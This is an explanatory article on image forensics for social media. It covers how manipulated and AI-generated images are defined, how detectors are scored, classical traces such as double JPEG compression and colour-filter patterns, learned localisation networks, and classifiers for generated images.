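# Detecting manipulated and AI-generated images on social media

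## What is a manipulated image, and how is a detector scored?

Image forensics is the study of digital images for evidence of how they were made and whether anyone has changed them. It draws on signal processing and computer vision, and researchers had worked on photo forgery for more than twenty years when *Deep Learning for Multimedia Forensics* (Amerini, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the field. An examiner can spend hours on one disputed photograph, such as one in a court case, but a large social media platform receives far too many images for that, most of them ordinary photographs. At that scale, platforms and researchers use detectors, which are programs that judge whether an image is manipulated. Many detectors are classifiers, trained on labelled examples of manipulated and unmanipulated images.

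A manipulated image is one whose content someone changed after capture, or one that an AI system generated. This definition covers several different kinds of image, but it excludes unaltered photos shared with a false caption or context, which are one of the most common ways to mislead people with a picture.

### Edited, generated and miscaptioned images

In October 2026 a picture circulated on X that seemed to show George W. Bush and Donald Rumsfeld at a table with Osama bin Laden. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) traced it to a Department of Defense photograph taken at the Pentagon on 12 September 2001. In the original, Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, sits where bin Laden appears. Forensic researchers call this kind of edit splicing, which means copying part of one image into another. Conventional editing software has long been able to do this, but an AI editor could produce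 the same result, and the fact-check does not identify the tool used.

An AI-edited image also starts from a real photograph, but an AI tool changes, adds or removes part of the scene. In January 2026 Kristi Noem, then US Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church. Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later the White House posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Armstrong was sobbing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, said in CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* that it was unclear how the photograph was changed, but that AI was probably used.

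A wholly AI-generated image is made without an underlying photograph. One that spread in October 2026 showed protesters with fireworks and Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower. Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) identified it as AI-made from several visual glitches and SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their output.

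The remaining case is the miscaptioned image, an unaltered photograph with a false account of what it shows. On 8 July 2026 President Trump posted an image on Truth Social as evidence of American "retribution" against Iran. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that it was a real photograph of an Israeli attack on 15 June 2025.

A detector that works only from pixels cannot catch a miscaptioned image, because the falsehood lies in the relation between the picture and the words. The photograph of the Israeli attack would get the same score under a true caption as under a false one. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) therefore used miscaptioned photographs as their genuine class when they tested detectors on images from X, so "real" was the correct answer for every one of them. Miscaptioned photographs made up about 60% of the misleading images that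 they collected from Community Notes, the system through which X's users add corrections to posts.

A post can also combine an altered image with a false claim about where and when it was taken. In October 2026, a picture of a woman with a "Refugees welcome here" sign circulated as if it showed that month's protests in Paris. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that it was an AI-altered version of a photograph taken in London in 2016. A detector might catch the alteration, but it could not supply the right city or year.

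### Where editing begins

The definition of a manipulated image depends on the word "content", whose boundary is not clear-cut. Amerini and colleagues use "forgery" for any change to an existing image made with conventional editing software, including resizing and colour correction as well as the insertion of a new object. By that usage, a holiday photograph with a brightened sky is a forgery. Few people would agree, and the narrower, content-based definition excludes it. But edits that the narrower definition excludes can also leave traces in the pixels. Resizing forces the software to compute new pixels from old ones, and contrast adjustment leaves peaks and gaps in the distribution of pixel values. Forgers use both operations to make a pasted object fit its surroundings, and magazine picture desks use them every day. Amerini and colleagues note that traces of resizing show only that someone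 processed the image, not that someone manipulated it.

Phone cameras also make it harder to define a manipulated image, because they process pictures before anyone opens an editor. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, a list of standard labels from the news industry's technical standards body, has a separate entry for pictures that a device builds by merging several frames automatically, as smartphones do for high-contrast scenes. The merging may use AI, but not generative AI. IPTC describes the result as "sampled from real life", which seems right even though no single exposure looked like the finished picture. Another label covers algorithmic changes that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening and noise reduction.

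IPTC also once had a label for minor human edits, with a retouched magazine photo as its example. In September 2024 it replaced that label with a general one for human editing, which covers both small and large changes. Its label for editing with generative AI is just as broad. A photographer who removes a speck of dust with a generative tool and a person who adds tears to a stranger's face could both correctly apply it. The labels record how an image was edited but not whether the edit misleads anyone, so the people who assemble a test set for detectors have to judge that themselves. A detector's measured accuracy depends partly on which edits they count as misleading.

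### What an image file holds

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness. The file usually also holds metadata, which is information about the image such as the camera model, the time of capture or the software that last saved it. IPTC recommends that AI image generators write a standard value, "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", into the metadata of every image they produce. But metadata is stored separately from the pixels, so a program can delete or rewrite it without changing them. A missing AI label is therefore not evidence that an image is a photograph.

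JPEG, the most widely used format for photographs, stores an approximation of the pixels, and how it does so matters a good deal to forensics. Under the standard from CCITT (1992), an international telecommunications body, the encoder first cuts the image into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform to each block, which converts the 64 pixel values into 64 frequency coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one fixed pattern. One pattern is flat, and its coefficient gives the block's average level; the other 63 are waves, from broad gradients to fine checks. Almost nothing is lost up to this point, because adding the 64 patterns at these strengths restores the block.

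The loss comes from rounding. Each coefficient has its own step size, and ISO/IEC (1993), which issued the same standard, gives the rule:

stored value = round(coefficient ÷ step size)

restored value = stored value × step size

If a coefficient is 37 and the step size is 10, the encoder divides to get 3.7, rounds it, and stores 4. The decoder multiplies 4 by 10 and gets 40, so the original 37 is lost. A coefficient of 4 becomes 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the pattern disappears from that block. Encoders generally use larger steps for fine patterns, where the eye is less likely to notice the errors.

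Every value at that frequency is now a multiple of 10. The step sizes come from a table, and the standard prescribes no default table, so cameras, editors and platforms can each choose their own. If a platform then saves the picture again with a step of 7, the 40 becomes 5.7, rounds to 6 and comes back as 42. This second save is called recompression, and it leaves marks that depend on the first. The marks help reconstruct a file's history, but Amerini and colleagues point out that they do not prove manipulation, since people also recompress photographs just to shrink them or change the format.

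### Detection, localisation and attribution

Detection means deciding whether an image is manipulated. Localisation means marking the altered pixels. Attribution means identifying the image's source, which may mean the camera, the AI generator, the account that posted it or the person behind the account.

Succeeding at one of these tasks does not mean succeeding at the others. For the Pentagon picture, a perfect detector would return "manipulated" and a perfect localisation tool would outline bin Laden, but neither result would identify the forger. The X post that Lead Stories examined does not help much either, because the user only asked the chatbot Grok whether the photo was real and may have found it anywhere. With the Eiffel Tower image, there is nothing to localise because the generator produced the entire frame.

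Attributing a manipulated image can mean identifying the account that published it, the tool that altered it, or the person who made the edit. In the case of the arrest photograph, the publisher was known because the White House posted the altered version from its official account. The tool was harder to identify. The Intercept (2026) reported that Google's watermark check at first flagged the image as the work of Google's AI tools, but gave different responses in later tests. Neither the account nor the tool identifies the person who made the edit.

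### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most specialised detectors, meaning models trained only to tell manipulated or AI-generated images from photographs, give each image a numerical score. A higher score means the image looks more like the manipulated examples in the training data. The operator picks a threshold and flags every image that scores above it. Chrysidis and colleagues, for instance, ran a detector called SPAI with a threshold of 0.5.

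Suppose an operator tests a detector on 100 manipulated images and 100 genuine photographs, and the detector gives each image a score from 0 to 1. The table shows hypothetical results for these images at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Manipulated images flagged | Photographs wrongly flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 90% | 40% | 69% | 75% |
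| 0.5 | 75 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 75% | 20% | 79% | 77.5% |
| 0.7 | 55 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 55% | 8% | 87% | 73.5% |
| 0.9 | 30 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 30% | 2% | 94% | 64% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 75 of the 100 manipulated images, so its recall, the share of manipulated images that it flags, is 75%. It also flags 20 of the 100 photographs, so its false-positive rate is 20%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are manipulated, is 75 out of 95, or 79%. That precision holds only for a collection in which half the images are manipulated, and it falls as manipulated images become rarer.

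Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of photographs correctly accepted, here 75% and 80%. Guessing by coin toss, flagging every image and flagging none all score 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, equals balanced accuracy when the two groups are the same size, but it can be high for a useless detector when they are not. With 990 photographs and 10 manipulated images, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is still 50%.

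Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts false alarms from 20 to 8 but raises misses from 25 to 45. Lowering it to 0.3 cuts misses to 10 but raises false alarms to 40. The detector itself is the same at every threshold, and the operator chooses the balance between the two kinds of error. A newsroom that checks every flagged picture by hand may prefer a low threshold, while a platform that labels posts automatically has reason to prefer a high one, because each false alarm publicly labels someone's real photograph as manipulated.

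Two detectors can also have the same accuracy but make very different mistakes. Chrysidis and colleagues tested several multimodal models, which are general-purpose AI models that accept images as well as text. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, each got about 70% of the images right. But Gemma flagged 70% of the AI-generated images and 31% of the genuine ones, while GPT-5-mini flagged 55% and 15%. The researchers asked each model for a single label, AI or real. This is simple, but it gives the operator no score and therefore no threshold to adjust.

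Where scores exist, researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. They plot recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated image scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph, with ties counted as half. A detector that ranks every manipulated image above every photograph has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.84.

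AUC measures how well the detector ranks images, but a detector that ranks them well can still make useless decisions. Suppose a change in the incoming images halved every score. The ranking would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.84. But no score could exceed 0.5, so an operator who had left the threshold at 0.5 would flag nothing.

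## How does image forensics find an edit in a photograph?

An examiner looks for an edit by searching for a mismatch within the photograph. A camera processes every part of a photograph in the same way. Light reaches one sensor through one lens, one formula fills in the colours that the sensor did not measure, and one table of step sizes controls the compression. Each stage leaves a faint regularity in the pixels, and an edit usually disturbs it in one place. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) divides these regularities into traces of capture and traces of compression. It also states the assumption behind most of the field, that a manipulated region has different statistics from the untouched region around it. An edit that reprocesses the entire frame, as some AI tools do, is hard to detect with almost all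 of the classical methods.

### Double JPEG compression

When a forger pastes an object into a photograph that a camera saved as a JPEG, then saves the result as a JPEG, the background has gone through JPEG's rounding twice, usually with two different tables of step sizes.

At one frequency, the camera might use a step of 5 and the editing software a step of 3. After the first save, every coefficient at that frequency is a multiple of 5. On the second save, the software divides these multiples by 3 and rounds, so 5 becomes 1.67 and is stored as 2, while 10, 15, 20 and 25 are stored as 3, 5, 7 and 8. No coefficient ends up as 1, 4, 6 or 9, so those bins are empty in a histogram, which counts how often each stored value occurs. Coefficients saved only once, with a step of 3, fill every bin.

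| Bin | Original values that reach it after step 5, then step 3 | Original values that reach it after step 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | none | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 7 |
| 3 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 10 |
| 4 | none | 11 to 13 |
| 5 | 13 to 17 | 14 to 16 |
| 6 | none | 17 to 19 |
| 7 | 18 to 22 | 20 to 22 |
| 8 | 23 to 27 | 23 to 25 |
| 9 | none | 26 to 28 |

Kwon and colleagues give a general formula for the number of original values that reach bin u, where q₁ is the first step and q₂ the second:

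n(u) = q₁ × (⌊(q₂/q₁)(u + ½)⌋ − ⌈(q₂/q₁)(u − ½)⌉ + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up. For bin 4 in the example, the formula gives 5 × (⌊2.7⌋ − ⌈2.1⌉ + 1) = 5 × (2 − 3 + 1) = 0. For bin 5 it gives 5 × (3 − 3 + 1) = 5. The pattern repeats every q₁/gcd(q₁, q₂) bins, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which is every five bins here. In the paper's example, saving at quality 70 and then at quality 90 gives steps of 7 and 2 at one low frequency, and only three of every seven bins fill. Real gaps are less clean, because software also rounds the decoded pixels between the two saves, and cameras and editors do not all round the same way.

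The pasted object was often a JPEG once too, but it lacks the pattern unless its old 8×8 blocks line up with those of the new picture, which happens at only one of 64 possible offsets. At the other 63, each new block straddles several old ones, and its coefficients no longer fall on multiples of the old step. The object then looks as if it had been saved only once.

An examiner does not know in advance which blocks are suspect, and the histogram of the whole picture mixes edited and unedited blocks. Lin and colleagues (2009) therefore estimated the probability that each block had been tampered with. A block with many coefficients in the bins that should be empty gets a high probability. In one of their examples, someone had removed a lion from a photograph and filled the hole with invented background, and the method marked the filled area.

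The method works on splices and generated patches pasted into a JPEG, provided that the second save was finer than the first. If the two steps are equal, a multiple of 5 stays unchanged, and *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) notes that histogram methods then fail. If the second save is coarser, the trace is weaker. With a step of 3 and then 5, no bin is empty. The bins receive 3, 6, 6, 3, 6, 6 original values in turn, a ripple that is harder to distinguish from the histogram's natural shape. *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) accordingly treats a high-quality save followed by a lower-quality one as the difficult case. Cropping also shifts the background's grid, causing methods built for aligned grids to miss the double compression, according to *Aligned and Non-Aligned Double JPEG Detection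 Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). Uploading a picture to a platform usually adds another save.

A misaligned block grid can itself reveal an edit. Blocks contain the most zero coefficients when a program divides the image along the grid from its last save. The program can therefore try every offset, find the one that produces the most zeros across the whole picture, and then look for regions where a different offset produces more.

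Neural networks can learn the histogram patterns, but only if they get the coefficients in a suitable form. Kwon and colleagues used about a million images, made with 1,120 different tables, to train part of their network, CAT-Net, to tell single from double compression. It was right on 93.9% of the test images. Four networks that received only pixels called every image singly compressed, so each was right 54% of the time.

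### Error level analysis

Error level analysis can reveal regions of an image that have different compression histories. The user saves a copy of the image as a JPEG at a known quality, subtracts the copy from the original pixel by pixel, and brightens the differences until they are visible. A region with a different history may change by a different amount when resaved, so a pasted object can stand out from its background.

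Unedited areas can stand out too. A coefficient of 0 stays 0 whatever the step, so a clear sky, whose blocks contain few non-zero coefficients, hardly changes and looks black. Hair, foliage, lettering and sharp edges have many non-zero coefficients, and rounding alters many of them, so these areas look bright even in unedited photographs. A viewer who takes brightness as a sign of forgery will therefore suspect almost any street scene. It makes more sense to compare similar textures, such as two faces in the same light.

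Brightness has no fixed meaning even when there is a real splice. Wang (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Error Level Modelling for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization*, illustrates forged regions of both lower and higher quality than their background. Brightness also depends on the quality the user picks for the copy and on how much the software brightens the differences. After several saves at the same settings, the differences shrink almost to nothing across the whole frame, including the edited part. Wang keeps the sign of each difference, which the usual picture discards, and trains a network on the signed differences instead of relying on a viewer's eye.

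### Colour-filter and noise traces

Most camera sensors are covered by a mosaic of red, green and blue filters, so each pixel measures only one colour and the camera computes the other two from neighbouring pixels. If the green values on either side of a red pixel are 100 and 110, a camera that averages them will give the red pixel a green value of 105. Real formulas are more elaborate, but computed values are still easier to predict from their neighbours than measured ones, and computed and measured values alternate in a fixed pattern across the frame.

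Forensic programs check each block of a photograph for the pattern left by the camera's color mosaic. Material that someone has resized, rotated or generated usually lacks it. An object pasted at its original size keeps the pattern but shifts it, unless the object lines up with the mosaic, as it does at one offset in four for the usual 2×2 layout. Because the pattern consists of differences between single pixels, it can be weakened or erased by JPEG compression, which rounds fine detail most heavily, and by shrinking, which recalculates every pixel. The check is therefore most useful on camera originals and high-quality copies.

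Noise is a coarser clue. A photograph taken in dim light is grainier than one taken in sunshine, and a splice can put the two side by side. To find the join, a program filters out the smooth content of the picture, measures the spread of what is left in each small block, and merges neighbouring blocks with similar values. This can expose an object from another camera or another exposure, or a patch that someone has blurred. But grass and gravel look like noise to such a filter, noise varies with brightness in untouched photographs, and phones smooth some areas more than others. A forger can also add grain to the finished picture. (One component of the noise is specific to the individual sensor and can help identify the camera, which is a matter of attribution.)

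### Copied regions

In a copy-move edit, a forger copies one part of a photograph onto another part of the same photograph, so the copied part matches the rest in camera, exposure and noise. Amerini and colleagues note that forgers do this either to duplicate something or to cover something up. They add that splicing, which combines two images, is typically easier to detect because the images usually differ statistically.

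The evidence for a copy-move edit is a repeated patch in the image. One common method finds distinctive points, such as corners, and describes the area around each as a list of numbers that changes little if the area is rotated or resized. It then looks for pairs of points with nearly identical descriptions. A single pair is weak evidence, but if dozens of points in one cluster match points in another, with the same shift and the same change of size, someone has probably copied the patch.

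A search for copied patches has few distinctive points to match on smooth surfaces such as sky, sand and plain walls, which forgers use to hide things. Repetition in a genuine photograph, such as rows of windows or printed logos, can also produce false matches. Even a real match does not show which patch is the original. The search finds nothing when the added material came from another photograph or an AI generator.

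### Shadows and perspective

Some checks use geometry rather than pixel statistics. If a scene has one light source, an analyst can draw a straight line on the photograph from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that casts it, and repeat this for other objects. All of these lines must meet at a single point or run parallel. If the line for one person misses the point where the others meet, that person or that shadow probably came from somewhere else. Perspective provides a similar check. Parallel edges in the scene, such as the top and bottom of a row of windows, converge on one vanishing point in the picture. The top and bottom edges of a sign on the same wall must converge there too, and if they don't, someone probably added the sign.

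Checks of shadows and perspective depend on where things are in the image rather than on exact pixel values, so they still work after compression and resizing have erased finer traces. They can expose a splice that puts people or buildings from two scenes together. But they need crisp shadows with clear matching points, or long straight edges, and usually a person to mark them. There are no shadows to draw lines from under an overcast sky, and too many in a room with several lamps. These checks can also miss small edits. For example, the picture the White House posted of Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing had been edited to change her expression, which didn't affect the shadows or perspective.

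### Networks that mark the altered pixels

Each classical check detects one kind of trace, so an analyst has to choose which checks to run. Learned localisation replaces this choice with a trained neural network. In a common design, the network receives the image's pixels and a noise residual, which is what remains after a filter subtracts from each pixel the value predicted from its neighbours. The filter suppresses the visible scene and leaves the fine texture where many traces lie. Researchers train the network on manipulated images paired with masks that mark the pixels the edit changed. The network then gives each pixel in a new image a score from 0 to 1, and the pixels above a threshold, usually 0.5, form the predicted edited region.

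The standard measure of success is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = pixels in both the predicted and the true region ÷ pixels in either region

If the edited region has 1,000 pixels and the network marks 1,200, of which 800 are correct, the two regions together cover 1,400 pixels. Intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by that total, here 800 ÷ 1,400 or 0.57. A perfect map scores 1 and a map with no overlap scores 0. Many papers instead report F1, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, here 1,600 ÷ 2,200 or 0.73. F1 is never lower than IoU for the same map, so the two are not interchangeable.

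Pixel accuracy is much less informative than IoU, because most pixels in most edited photographs are untouched. In the *LocateEdit-Bench* tests (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a network called ObjectFormer classified 94% of pixels correctly, but its mean IoU was only 0.60.

TruFor (2023) follows the two-input design, combining the pixels with a noise signal. SparseViT (2025) drops the hand-designed residual. Instead, it limits which parts of the image the network can relate to one another, so the network is less able to recognise whole objects and relies more on low-level traces.

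Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Webly-Supervised Image Manipulation Localization via Category-Aware Auto-Annotation*, put more of their effort into the training data. Handmade collections were small, and IMD20, one of the better known, has 2,010 forged images. So they gathered edits posted on the image-sharing site Imgur, along with the originals. An edit is much easier to find when the original is available for comparison, so a program could draw the masks that mark the edited areas. Where the forger had changed the original in place, the program subtracted one version from the other and used a segmentation network to remove compression noise. Where the forger had moved an object from the original into a different picture, the program searched for content that the two pictures shared. A filter then discarded masks with too few pixels labelled with high confidence. The resulting collection,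 MIMLv2, has 246,212 forged images.

A procedure called Object Jitter makes training examples from untouched photographs. It picks an object, then slightly enlarges it, overexposes it or alters its texture, and labels it as manipulated. The scene still makes sense, so the network cannot succeed just by detecting absurd content.

Qu and colleagues trained a network called Web-IML on this data. It takes images at 512×512 pixels and has no separate noise input. It combines features at several scales, draws a first map, and then uses that map to correct its output in two further rounds. On six standard test sets, its average IoU was 0.641, compared with 0.400 for TruFor. When trained on only two older datasets, Web-IML scored 0.515, so about half of its lead came from the new data. Retraining TruFor, an older design, with the new data also raised its average IoU on five test sets from 0.396 to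 0.521.

The second result is weaker evidence than the first because TruFor's largest gain, from 0.248 to 0.619, was on IMD20, and the program that drew the new masks had trained on IMD20 images. The improvement is still large in the six-set comparison, which leaves out IMD20.

### Do the gains carry over to AI edits?

Web-IML scored 0.846 on CASIA v1, a collection of small forged images from 2013, but only 0.439 on CocoGlide, the only test set that consists of AI edits. That was still higher than TruFor's 0.294. When Qu and colleagues added a collection of AI edits to the two older training sets, the score on CocoGlide rose from 0.285 to 0.394, but the average over all seven test sets fell from 0.494 to 0.376.

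CocoGlide is also an easy version of the problem because it contains only spliced edits. AI models that fill in part of a picture typically generate a new version of the whole frame, even when the user asks to change only one object. The software can then cut out the requested region and paste it into the original photograph, which is an ordinary splice. Or it can deliver the entire new frame, in which the background looks the same but the model has produced every pixel.

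Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases directly in *TGIF2*. They made about 272,000 edited images from 3,124 photographs, using Adobe Firefly and several versions of the Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 models. The table gives the average F1 for the three existing localisation networks that did best on splices.

| Network | Spliced edits | Fully regenerated images |
|---|---|---|
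| CAT-Net | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.64 | 0.13 |

CAT-Net does best on splices and worst on regenerated images. This fits its heavy reliance on differences in compression history, since a regenerated image has the same history throughout. Detection therefore depends as much on the editing tool as on the visible change. When Mareen and colleagues used Adobe Firefly in Photoshop in early 2024, it returned splices, and both CAT-Net and TruFor found most of the altered area. But according to *ManipShield* (2025), several newer editors that take typed instructions, including FLUX-Kontext and NanoBanana, make global edits.

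Further training can recover much of the loss if the examiner can anticipate the generator. Mareen and colleagues trained MMFusion further on regenerated images from all their models, and its F1 on such images rose from 0.13 to 0.74. When they used images from only one family of models, the improvement did not transfer to other families. A network trained on FLUX.1 edits scored 0.76 to 0.89 on new FLUX.1 edits, but 0.02 to 0.20 on Stable Diffusion edits.

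Wu and colleagues found the same weakness with editors that work from typed instructions. They built a set of 231,000 edits from four such tools and trained eight networks on it. With all four tools in the training data, mean IoU ranged from 0.60 to 0.77, but scores generally fell when the test images came from a tool left out of training. SegFormer performed best, although it is a general network for outlining objects and was not designed for forensics. Its lead may be due to how the benchmark was made. A segmentation program drew the masks by outlining the object named in the instruction, which favors a network that is good at outlining likely objects, whether or not it detects traces of editing.

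Without such training, the results are poor. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, in *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (November 2026), tested nine public localisation networks on edits by four recent tools, including Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2. For each photograph, they had the tool replace the same object twice, once with something ordinary and once with something that violates common sense, such as a cat with an extra head. On the ordinary replacements, TruFor and SparseViT had average IoUs between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on the photo collection. Even on the strange replacements, no network averaged above 0.29 on any of the three collections. The study does not establish how much of this poor performance is due to regeneration, because it does not report whether the tools also changed pixels outside the object.

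Zhuang and colleagues found that these networks respond partly to how odd the content looks. Average IoU was lower for ordinary replacements than for strange ones in 26 of 27 comparisons, and the gap mostly persisted when the pairs were matched for the size of the region or the amount of pixel change. In a sample of 500 pairs, the editing tool had failed to produce the requested oddity in 128, and on those pairs six of the nine networks no longer did better on the version meant to look strange. The networks also marked parts of unedited photographs that looked strange only because of perspective or viewpoint. In a set of 500 such photographs, the share with at least one wrongly marked pixel ranged from 1.8% to 100%, depending on the network. This bias is a problem for work on misinformation because forgers have every reason to make their edits look ordinary.

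None of these tests of newer edits included Web-IML, so its lead on the standard sets remains unproven on fully regenerated images. Another option is a whole-image detector, which looks for signs that an AI model produced the pixels. Mareen and colleagues report that such detectors can often recognise a regenerated image as synthetic but cannot show which part of the scene changed. The detectors can also flag a photograph that someone has only run through an AI enhancer, without altering the scene.

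## How do classifiers recognise AI-generated images?

A fully generated image has no untouched background to compare with a suspicious region, so a detector has to find traces that the generator leaves across the whole image. The earliest classifiers for generated images relied heavily on traces of upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a coarse grid of values into a full-size picture.

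### The traces of upsampling

Generators usually upsample in several rounds, often doubling the width and height each time. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, showed that the two most common upsampling methods use the same two steps. The network first inserts a row of zeros after each row of the grid and a column of zeros after each column. A filter then replaces the zeros with values computed from their neighbours.

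Take a single row with the values 1, 1, 1, 1. It doesn't vary, so its spectrum, which gives the strength of each frequency, has one peak, at frequency zero. Inserting zeros gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. These values alternate at every step, which is the fastest variation that a row of pixels can hold, so the spectrum gains a second peak at the highest frequency, as tall as the first. The same thing happens to any row. If a row of N values has the spectrum X, the row with zeros inserted has a spectrum X′ that contains X twice:

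X′(k) = X′(k + N) = X(k), for k from 0 to N − 1

The filter has to remove the extra copy. If it fills each gap with the full value of the left-hand neighbour, the row becomes eight 1s and the second peak disappears. If it uses 80% of that value, the row becomes 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and so on, and a second peak remains at one-ninth the height of the first. In transposed convolution, the network learns the filter during training, and the learned filter may not cancel the copy. The other method always repeats the neighbour's value. This leaves less of the copy, but turns a smooth gradient of 1, 2, 3, 4 into a staircase of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. A stronger filter would smooth the steps but also blur the picture, and a detector can learn to recognise blur.

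Generators can leave a faint checkerboard pattern when they enlarge an image. Zhang and colleagues found it in pictures from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from photographs. The frequency spectrum of one generated face had bright spots a quarter and three-quarters of the way along each side, as doubling the image's size twice would produce. Such patterns are easier to see in a spectrum than in pixels. The researchers trained classifiers only on pictures of horses and tested them on 14 kinds of image. The classifier given spectra averaged 92.9% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for the one given pixels.

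A developer can also train a generator to avoid these traces. *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020) showed that common upsampling methods distort the high frequencies of generated images. To correct this, it proposed adding a penalty during training for spectra that differ from those of real photographs, according to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026).

### Classifiers trained on one generator

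In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to detect generated images without specifying which trace to look for. Half of the 720,000 training images were photographs and half were generated by a single GAN, ProGAN. They then tested the detector on images from 11 generators, using average precision (where chance was 50%) to measure how well it ranked generated images above photographs.

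The classifier recognised images from many generators it had not been trained on, especially when the researchers randomly blurred and compressed the training images. This treatment raised average precision from 72% to 88% on images from BigGAN and from 67% to 98% on images from GauGAN, presumably because it made the network rely less on the most fragile details. But average precision fell from 98% to 66% for a face-swapping tool and from 94% to 64% for a tool that sharpens low-resolution pictures. Less varied training images also reduced performance, with the mean score falling from 91% to 81% when the researchers cut the number of object categories from 20 to 2.

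In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) tested the same classifier on images from diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The classifier still recognised over 99% of photographs as real, but it flagged only 3% of the images from one diffusion model and 5% of those from another. The spectra of images from two GANs, averaged over 2,000 images, had a clear repeating pattern, while those from the two diffusion models did not.

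According to Ojha and colleagues, the network failed because it could separate ProGAN images from photographs just by recognising ProGAN's pattern, so it never had to learn what photographs have in common. "Real" became what the researchers call a "sink class", which holds everything without that pattern. In the network's internal features, ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, while diffusion images were mixed in with the photographs.

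### Features from pretrained encoders

Ojha and colleagues therefore turned to features not trained to separate real images from generated ones. They used CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which converts a picture into a list of 768 numbers. They left the encoder unchanged and trained only a single linear layer on top, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The resulting detector, UnivFD, was again trained on ProGAN images, but it was 23 percentage points more accurate than the older classifier on images from diffusion models and other unfamiliar generators. Encoders trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection, did not bring the same benefit.

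However, the final features of such an encoder mainly describe what a picture shows, and a good generator can produce the same scene as a camera. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested their B-Free detector by training an encoder called DINOv2 in two ways on the same images. Balanced accuracy was 68.5% when they trained only a final linear layer, and 95.2% when they fine-tuned all the encoder's layers. They suggest that the earlier layers contain fine traces of generation that are mostly lost by the last one.

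Fine-tuning also gives a network many more ways to learn the wrong features. A single linear layer can only reweight existing features, while a fine-tuned encoder can develop new ones for any difference between the real and generated images in its training set, including differences that generation didn't cause.

### Reconstruction and perturbation

Another approach is to run the image through a generator and measure how closely the output matches the original. DIRE, a detector from 2023, uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and back again, then gives a classifier the difference between the original and the copy. This assumes that a diffusion model can reproduce a generated image more closely than a photograph. *LAID* (Chivaran and Ni, 2025) describes another method, whose reconstruction networks are trained only on photographs and so reproduce generated images badly. A large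 reconstruction error can therefore indicate either a photograph or a generated image, depending on how the reconstructing network was trained.

According to *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), DIRE's developers reported nearly perfect results on their own dataset, but the method's performance dropped drastically on GenImage, a benchmark with images from eight generators. Guillaro and colleagues tested DIRE on images from seven generators, including Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and FLUX, and its balanced accuracy was about 50% for each one. DIRE also requires a lot of computation because the operator has to run a diffusion model on each image.

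Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RA-Det*, instead make a small change to the pixels and measure how far an encoder's features move. In their tests, the features of generated images moved further than those of photographs. They also derive a lower bound on the average gap:

gap ≥ (ε²/n) × (Δ − B√(M/2)), plus a much smaller term

Here ε is the size of the change, n is the number of pixel values, and Δ and B describe the encoder's sensitivity. M is small when the generator has memorised much of its training data. The bound guarantees a gap only if the bracket is positive, which requires enough memorisation. For a generator that has memorised little, only measured results support the method, and these are favourable so far. RA-Det was trained only on ProGAN images, and its average score across 14 generators was higher than those of more than ten other detectors.

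### Shortcuts in the training data

The photographs in DIRE's dataset were JPEGs, while the generated images were PNGs, a lossless format. Grommelt and colleagues found the same flaw in several other datasets. A network can label most of the images in such a dataset correctly by detecting the rounding from JPEG compression, without learning anything about generators. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to match the labels in its training data but has nothing to do with the task.

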